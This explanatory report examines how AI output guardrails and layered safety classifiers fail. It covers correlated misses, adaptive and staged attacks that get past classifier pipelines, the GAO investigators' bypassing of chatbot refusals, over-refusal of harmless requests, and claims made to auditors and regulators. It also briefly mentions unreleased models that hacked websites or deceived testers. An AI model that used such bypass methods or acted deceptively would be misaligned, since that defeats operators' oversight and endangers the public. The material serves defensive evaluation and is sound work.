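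The same pattern appears in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of a program from one specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Many still failed in the same ways.

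None of these studies tested guardrails, so they only give a reason to expect overlap.

### Measured overlap between checks

The most direct measurement comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). Yang collected 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, and 560 of them ought to be blocked. One set of written rules and four language-model judges each gave a verdict on every action. The rules are 174 text patterns and use no language model.

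| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Written rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

For the two judges, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.43, close to the 0.5 in the example above. The rules and the judge missed almost exactly as many actions together as independent checks would have. Yang found no clear evidence that judges from different vendors overlap less than judges from the same vendor.

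To compare pairs with different bypass rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would have done equally well. If $P$ is the share that every layer misses and $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate bypass rates, the number is

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}.$$

The two judges in the table come out at 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge at about 2.1.

A text pattern is not always a good second layer, however. Yang's rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and similar systems, but the developers had not written the rules for those systems. The rules did much better on the other two sets, but the developers had tuned them on one and patched them after seeing their mistakes on the other. Nobody in the study tried to get past the checks, and an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid them.

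How well a check does by itself was also a poor guide to what it adds to another check. Yang tried an extra set of cloud rules, which cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations to a human as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. An operator choosing a second check should therefore test it on what the first one misses.

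Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against an automated attacker that adapted its search to each defence. The safeguards protected Vicuna-7B, a small, old model with weak safety training. One was a guard model that reads both requests and answers. The others included a filter for unlikely text, two probes and a system prompt that encourages refusals.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
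|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The six other safeguards together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six layers to the guard model made no detectable difference to protection, but the system refused more than three times as many harmless requests. These requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the system would refuse a smaller share of ordinary harmless requests. Of the 83 harmless requests that the full system refused, 23 got through every safeguard when each was run alone. Two of the layers change what the model receives or how it answers, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

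Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, none of which included the guard model. No pair did better than its stronger member. The correlations between the six weaker safeguards ran from 0.49 to 0.65, but two runs of the same attack against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Most of the overlap therefore seems to exist because some harmful requests are easy to get answered whatever the defence. Several of these safeguards also blocked almost none of the attacks at their thresholds, so they could add little to a pair.

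The guard model's 3% is not a general figure. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time.

Other second layers have done better. In Anthropic's first study of its classifiers, the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

### The FAR.AI and UK AISI pipeline

The best classifiers at the large AI companies are private, so outside researchers can't easily study how the layers work together. For *STACK* (2026), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues from FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute built an open version of these layered defences. They put one classifier in front of the open model Qwen3-14B to check requests and another behind it to check answers. An answer reached the user only if both classifiers' scores stayed below their thresholds.

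The output classifier did not receive the question, because text in the question that fooled the input classifier might have fooled the output classifier too. McKenzie and colleagues still expect real systems to include a classifier that receives both the question and the answer, to settle ambiguous cases.

The researchers used two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT has 313 requests on a wide range of subjects, from illegal goods to disinformation. ClearHarm contains only requests for which any proper answer would give information that might cause severe harm. They set each pipeline's thresholds so that it refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate they admit is too high for most products and favours the defence. An attack could try each request many times, and it counted as a success if any answer got the highest possible score for harm.

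Against three existing attacks, Google's ShieldGemma was the best of the purpose-built guard models overall. But Gemma 2, an ordinary language model, did better on both test sets when prompted with instructions and a few examples. ShieldGemma is a version of Gemma 2 with extra training for moderation, so that training appears to have helped less than a good prompt. When Gemma 2 was both the input and the output classifier, none of the attacks succeeded on ClearHarm. Because the comparison is between whole pipelines, this result doesn't show how much each classifier stopped.

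When McKenzie and colleagues attacked the layers in stages instead of all at once, the success rate on ClearHarm rose from 0% to 71%, or 33% if the attacker had no access to the pipeline while preparing the attack. They give operators several pieces of advice:

- Make every refusal look the same, whether the model or a classifier produced it, so that an attacker can't tell which layer to work on.
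- Run every check even after one has already blocked the request, because a quick refusal also reveals which layer it came from.
- Don't publish the guard model or a close relative of it, or offer it as a separate service where people can practise.
- Train the guard on private data, or build it from a base model that isn't public.

The first recommendation has a cost for honest users, since a notice that a classifier blocked the request helps them rephrase it or appeal.

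### What other layers can do that an output check can't

A second classifier does the same job as the first, but defences that act at a different point can stop some harm that no check on the answer would prevent.

Safety training reduces the number of harmful answers a model writes in the first place. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their attack on Llama-2-7b-chat, which has stronger safety training than Vicuna. With no other safeguard, the attack succeeded on about 15 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 74 for Vicuna. The two models differ in other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap. Anyone who can change the model can also remove this protection easily. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing methods for making a model resist tampering.

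O'Brien and colleagues instead deleted documents containing terms linked to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed. The filtered models showed little knowledge of biological threats and did as well as unfiltered models on other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, over ten times as many as models with the best alternative protection.

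The effect may grow with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests removing individual words and passages about medicine from training data, instead of whole documents. For its largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters, filtering made training on medicine about 7,000 times less efficient. These models are very small by present standards.

Filtering training data has two drawbacks. The model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another kind of training, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful topics, helped with this, but no combination of defences they tested held up when the model was both trained further and given harmful documents. Filtering also removes the knowledge for everyone, including virologists who need it, whereas an output guardrail can have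 a different threshold for a hospital than for the public.

Access limits keep the capability but restrict who can use it, as Anthropic does with Mythos. An output check usually can't do this, because it has no information about who is asking. Published measurements of how much access limits reduce misuse are hard to find. They can fail when an approved user's account is stolen or the user has bad intentions, and many legitimate users never get approval. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) extends the idea to things like laboratory equipment and reagents, which an attacker would need even with perfect instructions.

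For AI agents, permissions may matter more than any check on text. An agent without the password for the customer database can't delete it, however badly the agent misreads its instructions. A check on the final reply comes too late to prevent the deletion, because the agent has already acted. Microsoft offers separate checks on an agent's proposed tool calls and on the data the tools return, though it labels both as previews. The proof about action monitors is a good reason to check actions as they happen, but Yang's results suggest how often such checks fail when they have to judge from the wording. Permissions don't prevent harmful text, and an agent can still misuse an action it needs for its job.

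Later review of usage can find misuse that no check on a single answer can, such as a user who collects pieces of information that are each harmless over many conversations. It can also use slower and more expensive methods, because nobody is waiting for an answer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends building logs and referral to human reviewers into every stage of an agent's work instead of adding them as separate patches. But later review can't stop a harmful answer that has already gone out, and most of what a detector flags for reviewers will be harmless.

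### Four decisions when there is only one check

A mistake in one layer may not matter much when there are others, but an operator with a single guardrail has to get a few easily overlooked things right.

Azure's filter releases answers when it is down, and several other products do the same by default. If a check fails to run, OpenAI's guardrail library continues with the request unless the developer has turned on a stricter mode that raises an error. According to Cisco's manual page *Fail modes*, its security tool DefenseClaw has one setting for unreadable verdicts and another for an unreachable server, and both let traffic through by default.

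Short outages hardly matter for ordinary traffic. If a guardrail misses 5% of harmful outputs and is down 0.1% of the time, releasing answers during outages raises the total missed to about 5.1%. But 0.1% of a year is almost nine hours, and an attacker who notices an outage can send all their requests during it. A silent fault can also last much longer. OpenAI gives the example of a check that fails to run because the settings contain a wrong model name, so one typo could leave an application with no guardrail until somebody noticed.

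If a system blocks output whenever its guardrail fails, a guardrail outage also takes down the service. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* recommends blocking when safety-critical checks fail, such as those that remove personal data, and releasing the output unchecked when minor ones fail, such as adjustments of tone. TrueFoundry, another vendor, lets the customer choose for each guardrail and suggests starting in a mode that only records what the guardrail would have blocked. That is a sensible way to find false alarms, as long as the operator later switches to blocking. When the guardrail is the only protection against serious harm, the system should block output if the guardrail fails. An operator who can't accept the interruption could keep a simple backup, such as a list of approved replies.

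**Whether the guard and the model should share a base.** The main worry about a shared base is that the guard will approve text from a model like itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine language models judged whether other models' answers to exam-style questions were correct. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

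Judging whether an answer is correct is different from judging whether it is harmful, and the evidence on whether guardrails benefit from a different base model is mixed. In the FAR.AI and UK AISI tests, a Qwen classifier guarding a Qwen model also held the success rate of the strongest of the three attacks to 0% on ClearHarm. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers' scores had more in common than the scores of a probe and a separate classifier, although all had learned from similar data. Whether a check reads activations or text may therefore matter more than which model it comes from. For an ordinary guard model, a different base is still the safer choice if it performs equally well on the operator's own tests.

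Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes sliders that let customers set the severity that triggers the filter, separately for inputs and outputs. If the filter is the only defence, moving a slider changes the security of the whole product.

Users complain every day about answers that were wrongly blocked, but a harmful answer that gets through may never be noticed. Staff who handle complaints will therefore tend to want a looser setting. A reasonable rule would let them propose a change but require someone else to rerun the harmful test cases before approving it. The system would record both the proposal and the approval.

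Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can run it without the output guardrail, so the bypass rate is 100% however much the classifier improves. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer can't recall copies after a public release. Those copies keep only the protections inside the model. These are safety training, which a few hundred steps of further training may undo, or gaps in the model's knowledge, which take far longer to fill. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights shouldn't count an output guardrail among its defences.

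### When one layer is enough

One check can be enough when the worst output would do little damage. Suppose a shop's chatbot writes a million answers a month, of which 100 are rude or otherwise unacceptable, and a first check misses ten of them. A second check that also misses 10%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, would catch between four and five of those ten. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers, it could stop up to 10,000 good answers a month. At that rate, even before the cost of running it, the second check is worth adding only if one unacceptable answer is more than about 2,200 times as bad as one wrong block, and few shops would think so. If the ten missed answers could help someone make a biological weapon, most people would accept far more than 10,000 wrong blocks.

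A second check also adds little when the rule is exact, such as a requirement that every answer be a date in a fixed format or a number between 1 and 100. A few lines of code can check such a rule without error, though a correctly formatted date can still be the wrong date. Another check of the same rule would help only if the first had a bug. Developers can look for bugs before release, as Frost did when he compared two implementations of the same rules, so the finished product doesn't need to run both.

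A tight budget is a weaker reason to rely on one guardrail, but it can be a fair one. Two checks that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, together miss 5.5%. One better check that misses 5% catches slightly more and produces only one set of false alarms. In the Vicuna results, too, a single good guard model did far better than six weaker safeguards combined. A small company may also be able to test and maintain one guardrail properly but not three. Permissions cost almost nothing to run, so even a company that can afford only one check can remove every tool its application doesn't need, which leaves the check with less to catch.

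## What can be claimed to auditors and regulators

An operator who relies on a guardrail will eventually have to tell a customer, an auditor or a regulator how well it works. No amount of testing can support the claim "our system prevents instructions for making weapons" if it means a bypass rate of zero for every user and every phrasing. If the claim means only that the operator has installed a filter, it would be just as true of a filter that missed nine harmful answers out of ten.

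### Rewriting the claim

Amer and colleagues prove that some policies cannot be enforced exactly, and they recommend replacing "never output X" with a tolerated error rate. The policy should also state which use and which attacker the rate applies to, and who reviews the mistakes. An auditor can check such a claim because a test could show it to be false. The table builds up such a claim for an imaginary company.

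| Part of the claim | Example | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Usable instructions for making a listed chemical weapon | Whether a vague or partial answer counts as a miss |
| System | Output guardrail version 4.2 at threshold 0.6, behind one named model, with other filters off | Which layer did the work |
| Use | Customer conversations in English | Whether the result covers other languages or long documents |
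| Attacker | Fixed prompts from people who don't adapt | Whether anyone tried to get past this guardrail |
| Result | 0 of 1,000 harmful answers missed, 12 of 10,000 harmless answers blocked | How often it makes each kind of mistake |
| Date | December 1, 2026 | Whether the product has changed since the test |

The company could then write that, on December 1, version 4.2 let through fewer than 0.3% of harmful answers like those in the test, with 95% confidence, and wrongly blocked about 0.1% of harmless ones. This commits the company to much more than the word "prevents" would, even though it sounds weaker.

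Outside reviewers have asked AI companies for similar precision about whole models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, advises Google DeepMind to make the risk thresholds in its safety framework measurable and to set up an independent audit.

### What a clean test proves

The 0.3% comes from a short calculation. If the bypass rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance that a guardrail blocks all $n$ harmful items is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

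$$(1-p_{\max})^n = 0.05, \qquad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 trials, this gives 0.3%. The table also shows the limit when the guardrail misses a few items.

| Random trials | No misses | One miss | Five misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 1.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.105% |

An operator who wants to claim a bypass rate below one in a million would need about three million trials without a miss. Even if the bypass rate is at most 0.3%, a service whose model produces 1,000 harmful answers a day could still deliver up to three of them daily.

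The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 50 requests, each in 20 wordings. If $m$ is the number of wordings per request and $\rho$ the correlation between results for the same request, the test is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 95, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 3.1%.

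Selective reporting can make the limit meaningless. A guardrail with a true bypass rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a miss. If the developer runs 14 such tests with fresh prompts, at least one has about an even chance of showing no misses, so an auditor needs the results of all 14. Grading errors also raise the limit. If the judge overlooks 23.6% of successful attacks, as FAR.AI's judge did, a test of 1,000 prompts with no recorded misses puts the limit at 0.39%.

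None of these corrections helps with attackers who adapt, because such attackers don't pick prompts at random. Before the release of Fable 5, a private bug bounty produced 2,000 submissions and no jailbreak. Applying the formula to that number would give a success rate below 0.15%, though Anthropic made no such claim. Three days after the release, the US government already knew of a way past the safeguards.

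For attackers who adapt, it makes more sense to count each team's whole effort as one trial. If ten skilled teams each spend 40 hours on a guardrail and all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 26%. With 30 teams, it is still 9.5%. Few companies can pay for more than that, so an accurate claim about determined attackers will usually describe who tried, for how long, with what access, and what they obtained from the system.

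### What current rules ask for

None of the main rules sets a maximum bypass rate. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a technical standard. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also cope with faults, for instance through backups or fail-safe plans, and resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses.

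The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they will apply from August 2, 2028, according to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The European Commission had wanted to tie the dates to the arrival of technical standards. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, points out that the fixed dates will apply whether or not those standards are ready. If the standards are late, each provider will have to work out for itself what "appropriate" means, and a measured error rate would be a sensible place to start.

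The most capable general-purpose models fall under other duties in the same Act, which developers can show they meet by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model, and lists filtering of inputs and outputs among its examples. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who follow the code must also assign four jobs: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For a guardrail, this presumably means that the team that sets the threshold shouldn't be the only one that checks whether it is safe.

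California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and guarding against catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The law defines these incidents narrowly, mostly by death, injury or other serious harm, so a developer who learns of a jailbreak that has hurt nobody probably doesn't have to report it.

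Organisations that follow the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, are expected to test their systems for safety regularly, show that the remaining risk is within their chosen tolerance, and make sure that the systems can fail safely. An organisation would find it hard to claim that its system fails safely if the output guardrail releases everything when it breaks.

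### The EU ban on nudification apps

One recent EU rule does refer directly to a provider's safety measures. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), a ban on AI that makes sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on December 2, 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the articles. They ban a provider's system in two situations:

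1. The system's purpose is to make such material.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse that people notice or report.

Safeguards are no excuse in the first situation, but in the second the product's legality depends on them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that use someone else's system break the ban only if they use it in order to make such material.

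The articles give no threshold for "reliably". *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, says the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027. EDRi accepts that the harms are real but objects that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's procedure for adding prohibitions.

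It is still a matter of interpretation whether an output guardrail would be enough. A guardrail that checks only the finished picture has difficulty with adults, because the picture doesn't show whether they consented. The provider could block every realistic intimate image of an identifiable person, or keep separate records of consent. The ban also exempts edits that don't expose more of the body than the original did. A check needs both the original and the edited picture to apply this exemption, much as an exchange classifier needs the question. Consent isn't an issue with child sexual abuse material, so a check on the picture alone fits that part of the ban better.

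No guardrail can handle reports of misuse by itself, so the provider also needs people to receive them and fix the system. If the provider publishes the model's weights, anyone can run it without the filter. The second situation covers only outcomes that require no "significant technical modification". Deleting a separate filter takes so little work that a court might well decide the modification isn't significant.

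Before lawmakers settled the text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers with appropriate safeguards shouldn't be liable when someone jailbreaks their system. This seems fair to a small open-source project that has taken reasonable care. The final text partly reflects this position, because a system with adequate safeguards falls outside the ban. But providers have to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and they would struggle to argue that a well-known jailbreak was unforeseeable.

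The table shows how each rule may apply to an operator whose only defence is an output guardrail. The last column is interpretation, not settled law.

| Rule | Status | Would an output guardrail alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No. It may stop some manipulated outputs, but it can't make a credit decision accurate |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Probably not, given how often adaptive attackers get through |
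| California's frontier AI law | Binding on large developers | It can be one of the safeguards described, but publishing and reporting are separate duties |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Perhaps, for a low-risk use with good test results and a guardrail that blocks when it fails |
| EU nudification ban | Binding since December 2, 2026 | Perhaps, for a hosted service that blocks broadly and also acts on reports |

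### Four chatbots and an undercover test

Officials can also test a product themselves instead of relying on paperwork. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes secret tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bomb and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Each produced a plan in less than 12 hours, and GAO judged the plans workable after checking them with experts.

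In all four tests, the investigators' prompts led to refusals, deleted information or a suspended account, but the investigators got around these with common techniques. Citing the report, Brinsa (2026) notes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only when they improvised follow-ups based on the answers. All four companies would therefore have passed a fixed test set made of those first prompts.

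The companies' own counts look much better than GAO's. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company sorted the responses to more than 300 prompts into three roughly equal groups: harmless answers, refusals, and redirections to something less harmful. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that his team still got the dangerous information it wanted.

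Both counts can be right, because OpenAI counted responses and GAO counted plans. A harmful plan may need only a few bad responses, or may be assembled from responses that are each acceptable. An attacker cares about the plan, so a claim about misuse should include the success rate for whole attempts, with the rate of bad responses as a supplement.

Four tests is a small sample, but all four succeeded. If we treat them as random draws from attempts by similar investigators, the success rate is above 47% with 95% confidence, since $0.47^4 \approx 0.05$. GAO had allowed itself 24 working hours per test, according to Brinsa, and needed less than half of that each time.

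The tests provide much less evidence about output guardrails in particular, because GAO examined complete products and the results don't show which layer let the answers through. The results can't be used to rank the companies either, because GAO tested each platform on only one scenario and doesn't disclose which. GAO also says the information wasn't new, although the chatbots turned it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. According to FedScoop, Anthropic objected to the comparison between models and said it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail. All four companies say their products have improved since the tests, which may well be true but would need another test to confirm.

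### The FTC asks for documents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has started by demanding company records instead. On October 14, 2026, it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26.

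The request for marketing materials is the most relevant part for anyone who writes claims about guardrails. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a technical standard for filters. It can compare what a company told its customers with what the company's own tests showed. A mismatch would be easy to show if a company advertised that its filter "prevents" something while an internal report gave a bypass rate of 5%. State attorneys general took a similar approach on the day of the subpoenas, when they sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about how safe its chatbot is.

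The FTC's demands are a step in an investigation and don't show that either company deceived anyone. The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so the filters on public chatbots may be a small part of the inquiry. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

### What an auditor needs to see

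GAO had to work from outside and the FTC had to use legal force, but an auditor whom the operator has hired can simply ask. For a system that depends on one guardrail, the list should include:

- a log of every block, with the time, rule, score and guardrail version
- an estimate of misses, from a later review of delivered answers
- every change to the threshold, with the reason and the person who approved it
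- periods when the guardrail was down, and what happened to the traffic
- results on a test set that the developer has never had
- appeals, including how many succeeded and how long they took
- retests after each update to the guardrail or the model

An operator can easily log what a guardrail blocks, but not what it misses. Random checks hardly help when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a service with a billion messages a day, the guardrail missed 50 harmful ones, so a random sample of 100,000 delivered messages would contain one only about once in 200 samples. Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on messages that scored just below the threshold, but they still overlook the misses with low scores, which are the ones a skilled attacker produces. To estimate those, the auditor has to send known harmful examples through the system.

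The auditor should keep the test examples from the developer, because a guard can do very well on familiar prompts and badly on new ones, as Qwen3Guard did. Sending the examples to a live service puts them in its logs, so the auditor also needs to replace them regularly.

Silent updates are easier to catch, because a classifier with fixed settings gives the same text practically the same score every time. The operator can resubmit 100 stored texts every morning and compare the scores. If they have changed, the supplier has probably changed something, which is a reason to run the full test. This works less well with a language-model judge whose verdicts vary at random, or with a service that returns only a yes or no.

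An auditor also needs a way to test the model without the guardrail to find out what the guardrail contributes, since a low attack success rate may come mostly from the model's own refusals. In that case, more attacks would succeed if an operator put the same guardrail in front of a model that refuses fewer of them.

Outsiders can only approximate how much protection comes from safeguards outside the model. An audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research centre, compared the public chat websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with the same companies' developer interfaces, and treated the difference as the protection added by the consumer product. The developer interfaces may have their own filters, so this probably misses some of the protection outside the model. Meta AI had no public developer interface, so the centre could test only its consumer product.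 Government testers have had much better access. OpenAI gave the British government unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with no guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models, according to CyberScoop.

Records are of little use if nobody can act on them. Amer and colleagues want policymakers to ask who can question and repair a system, and whether those people have the information, time and authority to suspend it. They don't consider a human approval step enough on its own. The Future of Life Institute found that even at a company as large as Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

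### The privacy cost of logs

All this evidence contains people's private conversations. In the example with a billion messages a day, the guardrail blocks about 500,000 harmless messages daily. If the operator keeps them for 30 days, the log holds 15 million harmless messages. Many would be medical questions or companies' descriptions of their own security weaknesses, because guardrails tend to wrongly block messages about subjects like disease, poisons and computer security. Anyone who stole the log would get the most sensitive part of the traffic, already separated from the rest.

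An operator can reduce the risk by keeping less text. The score, rule, version and time of each block are enough to count blocks and trace changes to the threshold, and they contain little private information. Reviewers need the full text only for a sample and for appeals, and the operator can delete it after a few weeks. But deleting it that soon makes it harder to detect a user who collects individually harmless pieces of information over several months, or to count how often attackers used a technique before anyone discovered it.

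Operators can also use the log to settle disputes. After GAO's tests, two of the companies deleted parts of the investigators' chat history, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error, according to Brinsa. A short log entry with the reason for each deletion would have shown which it was without storing the conversation. Operators also have to balance record-keeping against privacy for legal reasons, since the FTC has asked Anthropic and OpenAI about both their safeguards and their privacy policies in the same set of demands.

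### Harms outside the categories

A guardrail can pass every test on the categories it covers and still leave the operator liable. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski give the examples of discrimination and of plausible but wrong medical or financial advice, neither of which need contain alarming words. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was polite, and a content filter would have classed it as harmless.

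An operator could write a rule against misleading advice, but the guardrail would need the correct facts to apply it. This is feasible for an airline's refund policy, because a judge model can compare each answer with the published terms. But to check open-ended medical advice, the guardrail would need more medical knowledge than the model it checks.

Discrimination is harder still, because it may not be visible in any single answer. Suppose a bank's assistant encourages 60% of one group of customers to apply for a loan and 45% of another group with the same finances. An auditor would need about 170 answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a guardrail that checks one answer at a time does not compare the groups.

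Burt and colleagues suggest that legal teams ask what risks the guardrail leaves out, how consistent it is, what evidence shows that it works and what happens when it fails. They also warn that adversarial testing misses most of the problems that arise in ordinary use. All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this field, and they discuss word lists at length and describe guardrails as simpler than the best current ones are. Their point that guardrails miss harms outside their categories still applies to more advanced ones, because a better classifier for violence still won't detect bad financial advice.

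### Continuous testing and small companies

Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences* describes NIST's advice to keep attacking and updating guardrails as a move away from "one and done" security. CADE's *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails* says the advice also includes monitoring for misuse and unusual behaviour. A single test doesn't stay valid for long, because attack techniques spread and suppliers update models. The companies said GAO's results from the spring were out of date before the public could read them in November.

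An obvious objection to this testing is that small companies can't afford it. Showing that the bypass rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful prompts without a bypass. If a person spends two minutes checking each result, that is 100 hours of work. This is a small amount for a large laboratory, but it would take one employee of a small clinic two and a half weeks. If the clinic had to repeat the test every month, it might reasonably decide to have no chatbot, or to have one and skip the tests.

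Much of this work doesn't need repeating at every company. If 1,000 customers use the same guardrail, the vendor can run the attack tests once per version and give all of them the results. Each customer then needs only a smaller test of its own rules, threshold and typical questions. Checking 300 prompts takes about ten hours, and finding no failures puts the failure rate below 1%. That is probably good enough for a chatbot that books appointments, but not for one that advises on doses of medicine. Customers also have to trust the vendor's results, so it makes sense for an independent auditor to repeat some of the tests.

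The law makes some allowance for a company's size, mainly in the penalties. Jarovsky explains that under the nudification ban, the cap on fines for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. A company with a turnover of €10 million would therefore face a fine of at most €700,000 instead of €35 million. Its safeguards would still have to be "reasonable and adequate", and the text she quotes has no separate standard for small providers.
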